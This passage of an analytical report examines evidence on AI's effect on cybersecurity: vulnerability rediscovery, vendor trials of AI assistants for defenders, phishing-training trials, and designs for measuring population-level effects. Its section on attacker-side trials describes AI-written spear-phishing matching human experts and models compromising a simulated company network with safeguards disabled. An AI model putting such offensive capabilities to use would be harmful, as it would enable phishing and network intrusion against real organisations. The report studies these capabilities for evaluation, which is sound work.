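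This side effect was central to an argument about whether finding flaws does any good. In *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (2005), the security engineer Eric Rescorla argued that publishing a flaw exposes everyone who is slow to install the fix, so finding it is worthwhile only if attackers would probably have found it themselves. He looked at how quickly people had found flaws in several operating systems and saw no clear sign that the rate fell as the systems aged. If flaws are that plentiful, removing a few makes little difference, and an attacker is unlikely to come across the same ones.

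In their 2006 paper *Milk or Wine*, Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter challenged the data. They tracked flaws in OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers take unusual care over security, across 15 versions and seven and a half years. Of the reported flaws, 62% were already there when the study period began, and people reported these old flaws less often over time. So the supply of old flaws does shrink, but slowly. It took at least 2.6 years to find half of the old flaws that were reported. OpenBSD is probably a favourable case, since most of its code had not changed and its developers were looking hard for flaws.

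*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a 2017 RAND study by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart, provides the best-known estimate of how often two parties find the same flaw. It used data on more than 200 zero-day exploits that a private group had kept secret. On average, an exploit and the flaw behind it survived for 6.9 years. In any one year, outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7% of the flaws in such a stockpile. The true overlap must be higher, because the data would not include another group that found the same flaw and also kept it secret.

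Whether 5.7% is high enough to justify the search depends on how the harm from secret attacks compares with the harm from publishing flaws. For example, a flaw that attackers find in secret might do $1 million of harm, while publishing a flaw might lead to an average of $40,000 of harm from attacks on slow patchers. Finding and publishing flaws would then reduce harm if attackers would have found more than 4% of them. The average discovery would prevent a net $17,000 of harm at 5.7% and $260,000 at 30%. If AI made attacks on slow patchers five times as harmful, the break-even point would rise to 20%, and the search would do net harm at 5.7%.

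The overlap could be higher if attackers and defenders use similar AI models. Human researchers have different habits and look in different places, but two models with similar training may well find the same flaws when they search the same code. Anthropic says that language models' scores on CyberGym, an academic test of finding vulnerabilities, rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026. If two models each find 85% of the same set of flaws, they must have at least 70% of the set in common, so each would find more than four-fifths of what the other found. However, people had already discovered the flaws in CyberGym, and the overlap on unknown flaws in large programs is probably lower.

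There is little direct evidence from 2026. In September, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) identified 18 of Anthropic's findings that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them, and described several researchers reporting the same AI-found flaw. Those 18 were about 0.7% of the roughly 2,700 entries in the ledger at the time, but the count leaves out anyone who found a flaw and didn't get it fixed, including the attackers who matter most.

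Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), published in November, reports "a higher rate of vulnerability rediscovery" as models improve, but gives no figure. In response, from January 2027 Anthropic will give maintainers 30 days instead of 90 to fix serious flaws before it publishes them, and 45 days for the rest. It reasons that a flaw one model can find is increasingly likely to be found by another, so secrecy protects users for less time. A company that only wanted good publicity would have little reason to shorten the deadline, since doing so annoys maintainers and will make more flaws public before they are fixed.

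If Anthropic is right, finding flaws has become more valuable, but only for flaws that get fixed. The more alike the models are, the sooner an attacker will find a flaw that is still waiting in the queue. In June VulnCheck asked how many of the findings then awaiting review would be exploited before Anthropic got to them, and nobody has published an answer. Anthropic's ledger could eventually help answer this, because each entry has a date and a sealed fingerprint of the finding, which outsiders can check once the details come out. They could then count how many of the flaws attackers exploited had already been in the queue.

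The new policy will also affect next year's numbers. Anthropic has given maintainers another 30 days on serious flaws already past the 90-day deadline, after which it will publish the details. Some of these flaws may still have no fix, so a rise in exploited flaws early in 2027 could come partly from the change in disclosure policy. Once a fix is out, Anthropic will wait 30 days before sharing full technical details, down from 45, but the median organisation in Verizon's data took 43 days to finish patching even the flaws that attackers were known to be using.

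## Controlled trials of AI-assisted defense

In a controlled trial, unlike in complaints, claims and flaw counts, researchers set the attacks themselves, so they know how many each defender faced and missed. In a randomized trial, chance also decides who gets the tool, so researchers can attribute a difference in results to the tool rather than to differences that existed beforehand (*Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems*, 2026, glossary). Most published randomized trials of AI for defenders are Microsoft's tests of its own Security Copilot, an AI assistant for security and IT staff.

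### Microsoft's trials of its own assistant

*Randomized Controlled Trial for Copilot for Security* (Edelman, Bono and colleagues, 2024) reported two trials. Participants logged into a simulated company system that contained the traces of a ransomware attack and an email fraud. They answered multiple-choice questions about the attackers' scripts, the facts of the incident and the right response, and wrote a summary of what had happened. Half had Copilot. The first trial, in October 2023, used novices with basic IT skills. The second, finished in January 2024, used professionals who already did security work for large companies.

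In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Security Copilot for IT Administrators*, Bono and Xu (2024) gave freelancers similar tasks, such as working out why an employee couldn't sign in. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent*, Bono, Cheng and Lozano (2025) tested an AI agent that helps administrators manage the rules on who may log in to what.

| Participants | Accuracy with the AI tool | Time needed for the same accuracy |
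|---|---|---|
| 149 security novices | 35% higher | 26% less |
| 147 security professionals | 7% higher | 23% less |
| 181 IT administrators | 35% higher | 30% less |
| 162 identity administrators | 48% higher | 43% less |

The professionals gained the least from Copilot, and their result matters most for companies that already have a security team. They scored 9.74 out of 15 with Copilot and 9.07 without it. They also took 26% longer with Copilot to choose the right response to an attack. Edelman and colleagues suggest that they were slower because Copilot often took more than 20 seconds to open and the task was short.

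The time savings are partly an estimate. Many novices without Copilot gave up and guessed, so the control group finished only about five minutes after the Copilot group. Edelman and colleagues therefore used the relationship between time and accuracy within the control group to estimate how long it would have needed to match the Copilot group's accuracy. For example, if control participants who scored one point higher took four minutes longer, the method would add about ten minutes to the control group's time, because the Copilot group scored 2.5 points higher. This works only if spending longer produces better answers. It apparently didn't on Bono and Xu's multiple-choice questions, where control participants who took longer scored lower. On those questions, the method showed Copilot users taking 25% longer.

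Participants misjudged how much time they saved. Novices thought Copilot had saved them 38 minutes on average, about seven times the actual difference between the groups. A vendor that surveyed satisfied customers instead of running a trial would have published a figure close to 38 minutes.

In the summary task, the professionals with Copilot included 6.95 of 15 key facts, compared with 4.67 for those without. The language model that counted the facts was not told to look for unsupported claims, so a summary with seven true facts and three invented ones would have received the same content score as one with only the seven true facts. Participants could also paste in Copilot's summary, so this part of the trial largely tests Copilot's summaries.

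Edelman and colleagues disclosed most of these weaknesses. They also warned that they had tailored the tasks closely to what Copilot can do, and that the professionals had to work without their usual tools. Microsoft's early publicity was less careful. Microsoft first announced a 44% accuracy gain for novices, a figure that appears in the text, though not the headline, of Windows Central's *Microsoft's Security Copilot is helping cyber responders be 73% more accurate*. The gain fell to 35% after the researchers changed their rules for excluding participants.

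### Sorting reported emails

The most informative of Microsoft's trials concerns an agent that sorts the suspicious emails employees report. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) randomly assigned 167 professional analysts to three groups and had each analyst judge 25 real emails. The first group had no AI. The second saw the agent's verdicts and reasons, and its emails were ordered so that those the agent classified as malicious came first. The third saw the same order without knowing that an AI had produced it. Comparing the last two groups separates the value of the ordering from the value of the explanations.

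The agent had sorted all 93 emails in the original collection correctly, so Bono introduced errors by swapping some of its verdicts. The resulting queues matched the output of an agent that catches 80% of malicious emails and is right 80% of the time when it labels an email malicious, close to the rates Microsoft measures on large samples.

The headline result, that analysts with the agent found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute of their time, assumes a perfect agent. The figure falls to about five if the agent is 80% accurate, and to about three if malicious emails also make up 20% of reports instead of 12%. Around four-fifths of the gain came from skipping emails that the agent had cleared. Analysts did look at those emails in the experiment, but Bono calculated the result as if they hadn't, because Microsoft's product closes such emails without showing them to anyone.

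The second headline result is a 77% improvement in F1, a score that combines the share of malicious emails caught with the share of malicious verdicts that are correct. Most of the gain came from fewer false alarms. Without AI, only 42% of the analysts' malicious verdicts were correct. With a perfect agent and no cleared emails to review, all of them were correct, because the analysts saw no harmless emails to misjudge. The share of malicious emails caught rose much less, from 79% to 88%.

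With the more realistic agent, the share of malicious emails caught may have fallen. The agent passes on 80% of them and analysts confirm 88% of those, so together they catch about 70%, compared with 79% for analysts working alone. Adjusted for experience, the gap was four percentage points and not statistically significant. Bono concluded that the productivity gains came without any loss of protection. But Bono had earlier suggested three points as an acceptable margin, and a trial with about 50 analysts per group is too small to distinguish a harmless change from a loss of several points. If employees at a large company report 1,000 malicious emails a year, a loss of four points means 40 more are missed.

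Analysts who saw the agent's verdicts also trusted them too much. They missed 46% of the malicious emails that the agent had wrongly cleared, while the control group missed 17%. Bono treats this as another reason to stop showing analysts the cleared emails, since they mostly agree with the agent. But the analysts still caught the other 54%, so if the agent wrongly clears 20 of every 100 malicious emails, human review would recover about 11 of them. Whether that is worth the analysts' time depends on how much harm a missed email does, which the trial did not measure.

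Microsoft's marketing omitted these qualifications. In a product announcement for a March security conference, Microsoft (2026) described the results as coming from "independent randomized controlled studies", although Bono works for Microsoft and is the paper's only author. It also wrote that professionals with the agent "identified 6.5 times more malicious emails". The paper's figure is for malicious emails found per minute. Professionals with the agent could not have found 6.5 times as many in total, because the control group caught 79% of them.

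### What chance removes and what it leaves

Random assignment removes confounders, such as company size, that make surveys hard to interpret. Chance differences between the groups remain, but they shrink as the trial grows. A trial also counts every participant's result, good or bad, whereas a vendor's announcement usually covers a single success. Microsoft did drop participants who scored worse than guessing, but the phishing trial had only 13 of them, spread across all three groups.

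Randomization doesn't choose the question, however. A vendor decides which tasks to test and can decide not to publish a disappointing trial. A 2026 survey of research on AI in security teams, *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, classes the novice trial as a vendor's evaluation of its own commercial product, without independent replication. (It also credits the novices with the professionals' 7% gain in accuracy.)

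The trials also don't measure breaches. Faster analysts prevent more breaches only if attacks were getting through because analysts lacked time. Suppose a team receives 100 alerts a day, two of them real attacks, and has time to check 60 chosen at random. It will find 1.2 attacks a day on average. If an AI tool cuts the time per alert by 23%, as in the trial with professionals, the team can check 78 alerts and will find about 1.6 attacks, or 30% more. A team that already checks all 100 would show the same 23% saving in a trial, but it would still find two attacks a day and just finish earlier.

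Microsoft researchers have also studied Copilot in live security operations, without assigning it at random. They compared the change in average time to resolve a security incident at organisations that adopted Copilot with the change at other organisations, and found that adoption was associated with a resolution time about 30% shorter. This comparison accounts for fixed differences between organisations, such as size, but not for other changes made at the same time as adoption, such as hiring two more analysts or reorganising the team.

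The average can also fall without anyone working faster. If a team resolves ten serious incidents a week at ten hours each, and a new system adds ten trivial ones that take an hour each, the average drops from ten hours to five and a half. The team is doing more work, and the serious cases take just as long. Closing real attacks by mistake would also shorten the average.

### Evidence from outside the vendor

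Independent researchers have published other kinds of tests, but apparently no randomized trial of an AI defense tool on the scale of Microsoft's. For *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026) built an AI assistant for a working security operations center, a team that monitors alerts, and studied its use for more than a year. Analysts trusted the assistant more as they adapted it to their own needs, and they became more productive. The researchers come from the University of South Florida and Cyber Florida rather than a large vendor, but they were evaluating their own tool and had no randomly chosen comparison group. More trust is not always a good sign, as Bono's result on wrongly cleared emails shows.

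Newer models are much better at sorting alerts than those in the early Copilot trials, so the 2023 and 2024 figures are a poor guide to today's products. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), a benchmark without human analysts, GPT-5 classified 98% of alerts correctly on one dataset and 97.1% on another. The second dataset had 30 false alarms and five real attacks. GPT-5's only error there was missing one attack, which was 20% of the attacks. Five attacks are far too few to estimate a miss rate, but the example shows that when most alerts are false, a model can have high overall accuracy and still miss a large share of attacks.

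*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (November 2026) found the same trade-off in a larger simulation. A language model reviewed alerts from a detection system and closed about 90% of the false ones, reducing them from about 33 a day to three. It also closed 21 to 31 of the 59 alerts in which it could see evidence of an attack. This removed 12 to 17 of the 39 detected attacks from the analysts' queue, and the share of all attacks that reached a human fell from 53% to between 30% and 37%. A vendor could truthfully advertise the 90% reduction in false alerts. In practice, the shorter queue might also help analysts notice attacks they would otherwise have overlooked, an effect the simulation did not measure.

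### When a popular defense met a large trial

Phishing training is an older defense that many vendors sell and many employers require. A company sends its staff fake phishing emails, and anyone who clicks the link lands on a page of advice. Most laboratory studies found that this training helped, and several workplace studies without a proper control group found the same.

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of phishing training on more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large hospital system. The trial ran ten simulated phishing campaigns over eight months of 2023. The hospital used a commercial training platform, but the researchers did not work for its seller. They randomly assigned employees to one of four kinds of training or to a control group that saw only an error page after clicking a phishing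 link. Training lowered the average failure rate by just 2%. Failure rates did not differ significantly by how recently employees had completed the separate yearly security course.

The choice of phishing email affected click rates far more than the training did. Some emails fooled 1% to 2% of recipients and others fooled more than 30%. If a company tested its employees with an email that fools 30% at the start of the year and one that fools 2% at the end, its training vendor could truthfully announce that clicks had fallen by 93%. Clicks would have fallen about as far among untrained employees, but the company would need a control group to see that.

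The researchers also found out why the training did so little. A typical campaign fooled about 10% of recipients, so the other 90% got no training from it. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees formally completed fewer than 24% of them. Employees who completed interactive sessions were 19% less likely to click on a later lure, but they may have been more careful to begin with, because the study randomized which training employees were offered, not who finished it.

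An AI filter could avoid some of these problems because it works whether or not employees pay attention, so the phishing trial is weak evidence that AI defenses will disappoint in the same way. The trial does show how much smaller an effect can be in a workplace, where people have other things to do, than in a laboratory, where participants have agreed to do the exercise. Bono and Xu make a similar point about their own experiment, writing that "no laboratory can exactly replicate the nuances of live operations". Even the hospital trial measured clicks on harmless emails rather than breaches.

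### Trials of AI on the attackers' side

AI tools for attackers have also done well in trials. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 101 people, mostly students and others around universities, to receive one of four kinds of email. Ordinary phishing emails got 12% of recipients to click, compared with 54% for emails by human experts, 54% for emails by AI, and 56% for emails by AI with some human help.

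The gap between 12% and 54% is too large to be explained by chance. The tie between AI and the experts is much less certain, because each group had only about 25 people and the true rate for the AI emails could plausibly be between 35% and 72%. The participants had signed up for a study and expected targeted marketing emails, so they may have been more willing to click than an employee would be. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, a 2026 user study, found that participants rated AI-written phishing emails as more realistic than archived real ones (4.17 versus 3.77 on average), but it collected opinions rather than clicks.

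AI can now also attack simulated networks. On 1 December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. The two OpenAI models compromised the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run without human help, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The network had stronger security controls than the institute's previous ones and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre responded by telling organisations to reassess their resilience.

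GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Because the runs were all on one network, they are strong evidence about that network but weak evidence about the share of real companies that would be compromised. The institute had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the public versions would probably do worse. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* quotes the institute's warning that its test networks in April lacked active defenders and that models were not penalized for setting off alerts. The harder network still had no security team watching it, and a setup error gave the model a head start, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

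### Why the gains do not cancel

AI made phishing emails 4.5 times as effective as ordinary ones, measured by clicks per recipient. Microsoft's agent made analysts about five times as productive at finding phishing emails, measured by emails found per minute of an analyst's time. These figures don't show that defenders are ahead, because they measure different things and mostly apply to different emails. The agent sorts emails that employees have reported as suspicious. Someone whom an email has fooled usually doesn't report it, so the agent would help with that email only if a more suspicious colleague had received it too.

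The studies also involved different people. The phishing emails went to people around universities, freelancers and contract analysts did the Copilot tasks, and the network attack ran in a simulation with nobody on duty. AI might help attackers most against small firms with no security staff and help defenders most at large firms that can afford the tools. An average would then describe neither group accurately, and attackers could also shift from large firms to small ones.

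Even results from a single paper on the same kind of crime can't be combined. Heiding and colleagues also tested language models as phishing detectors, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet identified 97.25% of 363 phishing emails. If a filter let through only 2.75% of the AI-written emails and 54% of the people who received those clicked, an attacker would get about 1.5 clicks per 100 emails sent, compared with 12 for ordinary phishing with no such filter.

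The calculation assumes that attackers keep sending the same emails. They could run drafts through a similar model until one passed, or send eight times as many, which AI makes easy. The emails that slip past the filter may also be the most convincing to people. The detector made no false alarms, but it saw only 18 legitimate emails, so its actual false-alarm rate could be as high as 15%. A company whose filter blocked 15% of its legitimate mail would soon loosen it, and more phishing would get through. Attackers and defenders could not respond to each other in any of these trials.

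*Cybersecurity AI* (2025) put AI attackers and AI defenders into the same contest, in which each team had to protect its own systems while breaking into the other's. Defenders patched successfully in 54.3% of cases and attackers gained initial access in 28.3%, but the defensive advantage disappeared once a successful defense also had to meet operational constraints. Patching and breaking in are also different tasks, so comparing their success rates does not show which side has the overall advantage. The paper nonetheless concluded that defenders should rapidly adopt AI, and recommended the open-source framework used in the contest.

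## Study designs that could measure AI's net effect on security

The phishing trial at UC San Diego Health and Microsoft's trials of Copilot measured clicks, accuracy and speed. Forecasting aggregate risk requires data on breaches across a whole population, including firms that never bought the tool and may be worse off because others did. Researchers could get much closer to measuring this than they have so far, but they would have to separate three effects that headlines about foiled attacks tend to combine.

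### Three different effects

The private effect of an AI defense is the change in one firm's risk when that firm adopts the tool and other firms carry on as before. The population effect is the change in everyone's losses when many firms adopt it. The net effect is the difference between everyone's losses when both attackers and defenders have AI and what those losses would be if neither had it. People usually read vendor announcements as evidence about the net effect, although a foiled attack is at most one observation of the private effect.

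In this invented example, the table gives a country's breaches per year.

| | Defenders without AI | Defenders with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers without AI | 10,000 | 7,000 |
| Attackers with AI | 16,000 | 12,000 |

A hypothetical country suffers 12,000 breaches a year when both attackers and defenders have AI, 16,000 when only attackers have it, and 10,000 when neither does. Vendors could truthfully say that defensive AI prevents 4,000 breaches a year, even though AI as a whole adds 2,000.

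Researchers can estimate the difference between 16,000 and 12,000 by temporarily withholding a tool from some defenders. They can't withhold AI from attackers, so they can no longer observe the 10,000, the figure for a world without AI. Any estimate of the net effect therefore rests on a model of that world. Researchers could extend the trend from before attackers had useful AI, but this would attribute to AI the effects of everything else that changed, such as cryptocurrency prices or police raids on ransomware gangs. They could also rely on expert judgement, as Murray and colleagues did for attackers. A forecaster can partly do without the net effect if they have a sound estimate of the population effect and a reliable yearly count of breaches, which shows the direction of risk whatever the cause.

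### Safer adopters and an unchanged total

Suppose that 1,000 firms suffer 100 breaches a year and that half of them adopt an AI defense.

| | Breaches before | Breaches after |
|---|---|---|
| 500 adopters | 50 | 25 |
| 500 other firms | 50 | 75 |
| All 1,000 firms | 100 | 100 |

Adopters now suffer breaches at a rate of 5% and other firms at 15%, so adopters look 67% safer. Adopting the tool did halve a firm's own risk, from 10% to 5%, but the population effect is zero because attackers who failed against adopters went after other firms. A randomized trial would also have found 5% against 15%, and treating that difference as the tool's benefit would overstate even the private effect.

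These figures also don't show what would happen if the other 500 firms adopted. If attackers can always find 100 victims with a little more effort, the total would stay at 100. If they were relying on easy targets, they might give up once none remained, and the total could fall to 50 or lower.

Complete displacement is an extreme case, but some displacement in cybercrime is likely. Adams and Moore describe attackers moving to firms that look weaker based on their industry, size and apparent technical sophistication. Spillovers can also help other firms. A supplier that keeps intruders out protects the customers whose networks it connects to, and a patch for a flaw that AI found protects everyone who installs it.

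### The hidden car tracker

Economists have measured spillovers of both kinds for car theft. LoJack is a radio transmitter hidden in a car, which police switch on remotely and track when the owner reports the car stolen. Thieves can't tell which cars have one, so installing it doesn't make the owner's car less likely to be stolen than any other. In *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution* (1997), Ian Ayres and Steven Levitt contrast this with deadbolts and barbed wire, which criminals can see and may respond to by targeting a neighbour.

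A study that compared cars with and without LoJack would have found no difference in thefts. Ayres and Levitt instead looked at theft rates across whole areas, using LoJack's staggered rollout, which began in Massachusetts in 1986 and reached 12 markets by the end of 1994. According to *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997), a summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research, car theft fell by 50% in Boston after LoJack arrived, by 35% in Newark and by almost 20% in Los Angeles and Long Beach. These falls may have had other causes too. Ayres and Levitt estimate that every three LoJacks installed in a central city prevented one theft a year. Other crimes didn't change appreciably, so thieves don't seem to have switched from cars to burglary.

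Less than 10% of the benefit of LoJack, a hidden tracking device for cars, went to the owner or the owner's insurer, and the rest went to people who had not bought it. Police recovered 95% of stolen cars that had LoJack, compared with roughly 60% of stolen cars overall. The company could advertise that recovery rate, but it could not identify the individual thefts it had prevented, which made up nearly all of the benefit. Vendors' success stories could similarly understate what an AI defense does for the public.

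LoJack had a different effect in Mexico, where Ford installed it in certain new models in some states and advertised which ones. *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft* (Gonzalez-Navarro, 2013) found that theft risk fell by 48% for the protected cars, but 18% of the prevented thefts were replaced by thefts of the same models in states without LoJack.

That 18% is less certain than it looks. In a draft of the study, *Deterrence and Displacement in Auto Theft* (2008), Gonzalez-Navarro also counted thefts of other models in nearby states and concluded that displacement was almost total. Gonzalez-Navarro also explained that the Ford models made up only 6.5% of car sales in the states with LoJack, so even if thieves there had replaced every prevented theft with the theft of another make, the proportional increase in thefts of other makes would have been too small to detect.

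Attackers can see some cyber defenses, as thieves could in the Mexican case, but not others, as in the American one. An attacker can scan the internet and see that a server lacks a patch, but usually can't see whether an AI system is reading a company's logs. Hidden protection deterred car thieves because it raised their risk of arrest. Stolen cars with LoJack led to three times as many arrests as those without it, and the police in Los Angeles used the signals to break up 53 workshops that dismantled stolen cars. A ransomware gang that fails against one company usually loses a few hours and tries another. Hidden AI defenses will therefore probably deter less than LoJack did and displace more, though nobody has measured either.

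### Staggered rollouts

Companies rarely test a defense on themselves, because protecting one part of a network and leaving the rest exposed is impractical, as Adams and Moore point out. Comparisons between companies are easier, especially when a tool reaches them at different times. The standard method is difference-in-differences, which Ayres and Levitt's approach resembles. It subtracts the change in a comparison group from the change among adopters:

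effect = (adopters after − adopters before) − (others after − others before)

Suppose a provider of hospital software switches on an AI monitor for its northern customers this year and its southern customers next year. This year, the share of hospitals breached falls from 12% to 9% in the north and from 8% to 7% in the south. The estimated effect is (9 − 12) − (7 − 8), a fall of two percentage points. The north's higher starting rate doesn't matter, because the method compares changes.

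The method depends on the parallel-trends assumption that, without the tool, the north's rate would have changed by as much as the south's did. Researchers can't observe this directly, but they can check whether the two regions' rates changed by similar amounts in earlier years or, as Gonzalez-Navarro did, estimate a separate trend for each state and look for a break when LoJack arrived. Neither check rules out the effect of something else that happened in the north in the month the tool was introduced.

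Firms that choose when to adopt often violate the assumption, because many buy protection just after an attack, when their breach rate is likely to fall anyway. Suppose a group of firms normally has a 10% breach rate, has a bad year at 20%, buys a useless tool and returns to 10%. The method would attribute the ten-point fall to the tool. The vendor can avoid this problem by setting the rollout order for technical reasons or, better still, at random.

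A staggered rollout can also give a wrong estimate if the analysis compares late adopters with early adopters. Suppose the tool improves every year, so that the breach rate among early adopters falls from 10% to 8% in the first year and to 6% in the second, while the rate among late adopters stays at 10% in the first year and falls to 8% in the second. Both groups fall by two percentage points in the second year, so the estimated effect on late adopters is zero. Comparing adopters only with firms that have not yet adopted avoids this error.

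Displacement makes the comparison group worse off, so the comparison overstates the benefit. In the example of the 1,000 firms, the formula gives (5 − 10) − (15 − 10), a fall of ten points, although adopters improved by only five and the population as a whole did not improve. A similar problem arose in a dispute about policing in Buenos Aires. After a terrorist attack on a Jewish community center in 1994, the government put round-the-clock police on blocks with Jewish institutions, and an earlier study found that car theft there fell substantially compared with other blocks. *Do Police Reduce Crime?*, by Donohue, Ho and Leahy, re-examined the finding, partly because police had moved from the unprotected blocks to the protected ones. The same thing could happen if a security firm assigned its best analysts to customers in an AI pilot and left its other customers waiting longer.

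Microsoft's study of Copilot in live security operations had the same basic form, but the adopters had chosen to use the tool. A study of breaches would also need an outcome measure that doesn't depend on the tool, since AI monitoring can reveal breaches that firms used to miss. Investigators could examine a random sample of firms in both groups for signs of intrusion, though this would be expensive.

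### Randomizing supply chains

To measure the population effect, researchers have to vary adoption across whole groups of firms. A government could randomly select supply chains, each made up of a large manufacturer and the suppliers connected to its network, and pay for AI defenses at every firm in them. The difference in breaches between the selected chains and the rest would reflect both attacks that moved from one supplier to another and the protection a manufacturer gets when its suppliers are harder to break into.

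A better version would give the tool to no firms in some chains, a random half in others, and every firm in the rest. Suppose the breach rate is 10% in the chains without the tool, while in the half-covered chains it is 5% for covered firms and 15% for uncovered ones. The tool has then lowered the breach rate of covered firms by five percentage points and raised that of their uncovered neighbours by five. The fully covered chains would show whether the attacks stop when no easy targets remain, which the example with 1,000 firms could not.

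The main weakness is that attackers can move to firms outside the chosen supply chains. If they breach 25 fewer firms in those chains and 25 more among a million firms elsewhere, the breach rate elsewhere rises by 0.0025 percentage points, which no study could detect. The trial would show a benefit and miss the displacement, as a study confined to the Mexican states with LoJack would have done. Firms also belong to several supply chains, and a single flaw in shared software can cause breaches in hundreds of chains in one week.

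Randomizing whole sectors would contain displacement better, since some criminals specialise in one sector. But the US government recognises only 16 critical infrastructure sectors, so a trial would have eight in each group, and one bad campaign against hospitals could decide the result. No government appears to have run a trial of either kind with an AI defense. A fair first trial would give everyone the tool eventually, in random order.

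### How many firms a trial needs

Microsoft's trials could manage with fewer than 200 people each because every participant produced a score. In a trial that counts breaches, most firms have none, so researchers need many more of them. The usual standard is 80% power at the 5% level. This means an 80% chance of detecting an effect of the assumed size if it exists, and a 5% chance of a false alarm if the tool does nothing. If p₁ is the yearly breach rate without the tool and p₂ the rate with it, the number of firms in each arm of the trial is about:

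n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

For a fall from 10% to 8%, that is 7.85 × 0.1636 / 0.0004, or about 3,200 firms.

| Breach rate without the tool | Breach rate with the tool | Firms per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 430 |
| 10% | 8% | 3,200 |
| 1% | 0.5% | 4,700 |
| 1% | 0.8% | 35,000 |

The 1% rows apply to the attacks that matter most. In the UK government's survey, 1% of businesses had a ransomware attack in a year, counting attacks that failed.

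These are minimum figures. If only half of the firms offered the tool install it, a fall from 10% to 8% becomes a fall from 10% to 9%, and the trial needs about 13,500 firms per arm. Randomizing supply chains also raises the number, because firms in the same chain tend to have similar outcomes. With 50 firms per chain and a correlation of 0.05 between their outcomes, the trial needs 1 + 49 × 0.05 = 3.45 times the minimum, or roughly 11,000 firms in 220 chains per arm. Running the trial for two years instead of one roughly halves the number of firms needed, but by the end the vendor will probably have replaced the model being tested.

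A trial needs far more firms to measure an effect on financial losses than an effect on the number of breaches. Suppose the tool cuts the breach rate from 1% to 0.8% without changing the cost of each breach, and that the standard deviation of that cost is five times its average. Detecting the fall in average losses would take more than 900,000 firms per arm, against 35,000 for the fall in breaches. If losses follow the power law that Henderson and colleagues fitted to insurance claims, their variance is infinite and this calculation no longer works. Trials may therefore show whether AI defenses make breaches rarer, but on their own they probably can't show whether the defenses reduce total losses.

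### Insurers as experimenters

Cyber insurers are among the few organisations with enough client firms to run a randomised trial. An insurer could offer a free AI defense to a random half of its policyholders and compare the number of claims in the two halves. Insurance data have many problems, such as changing deductibles and careful selection of customers, but most would affect both halves equally. The insurer already records claims, so the main cost would be the tool.

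A trial that offered one arm an AI defense tool would need about 23,000 policyholders per arm to detect a 20% fall in claims, assuming a claim rate of 1.5% a year, which is close to Coalition's. Coalition has more than 100,000 policyholders, so it could run the trial alone if nearly everyone offered the tool used it. If only half did, the trial would need 98,000 per arm, or 196,000 in total, and several insurers would have to pool their customers.

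This design identifies the effect of the offer on claims. Dividing that effect by the share of firms that took up the offer gives an estimate of the private effect for those firms, provided the offer changed nothing else. The design provides little evidence about displacement, because attacks that move away from insured firms may land on uninsured ones. An insurer also has limited reason to care about attacks on uninsured firms. According to NBER, some insurers gave discounts for LoJack, but these were far smaller than the device's benefit to other car owners would have justified.

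No insurer appears to have published a trial like this with an AI tool. Coalition and some other insurers also sell security products, so a trial would be more credible if the insurer published its plan before seeing any claims data.

### Decoys

A decoy, or honeypot, is a computer or account that looks real but has no legitimate users, so anyone who tries to get in is an intruder or a stray scanning program. Security researchers have run them for decades. Decoys come closest to measuring attempts, the term in the loss identity that other sources barely measure, because the researcher knows exactly how many decoys there are and how long each has been online. If 1,000 identical decoys attract 40% more break-in attempts this year than last, a change in victims' willingness to file complaints can't explain the rise.

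Decoys can also test whether AI protection displaces attacks onto other machines. Researchers could set up small fake networks and, in a random half of them, put visible signs of AI monitoring on some machines. Attackers who avoid the marked machines are responding to the protection. If the unmarked machines in the same networks also attract more attacks than machines in networks with no marks, some attacks have moved there.

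Decoys attract an unrepresentative set of attackers. Most of the traffic comes from automated programs that try every address on the internet, and one such program can account for millions of attempts, so researchers need to count campaigns rather than attempts. A skilled group targeting a particular bank is unlikely to attack a decoy, and may recognise one if it does. Decoys without people behind them receive no phishing and can't be tricked into making a bank transfer, so they miss most of the fraud in the FBI's totals. Decoys also don't show how much a successful attack costs.

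### Registries

Since 2005, leading medical journals have required researchers to register a trial before enrolling patients, so that companies can't hide the trials that fail. Vendors could do something similar for their AI defenses by registering in advance an anonymized list of the customers covered, the product version and a definition of an attack. They would then report every attack on those customers, including the ones that got through.

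Such a registry would show what share of known attacks the product stopped, but it could not measure the product's effect without also showing what share an older product would have stopped.

The hardest registry entries to collect are the misses, since a vendor can't report a breach it never noticed. An outside auditor could check a random sample of customers for undetected intrusions, or compare the registry with insurance claims. If insurers paid for 12 breaches at the listed customers and only six of them appear in the registry, the vendor is missing about half. The definition of an attack also has to stay fixed, because a vendor could quickly raise its success rate to 99.9% by counting every scan as an attack. Because participation is voluntary, the vendors that sign up will probably be those that expect to look good.

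No registry of this kind appears to exist for AI defenses. The closest thing is Anthropic's ledger of software flaws. Its dated and sealed entries are hard to rewrite, but it doesn't include the flaws that Claude models overlooked.

### The Bureau of Cyber Statistics

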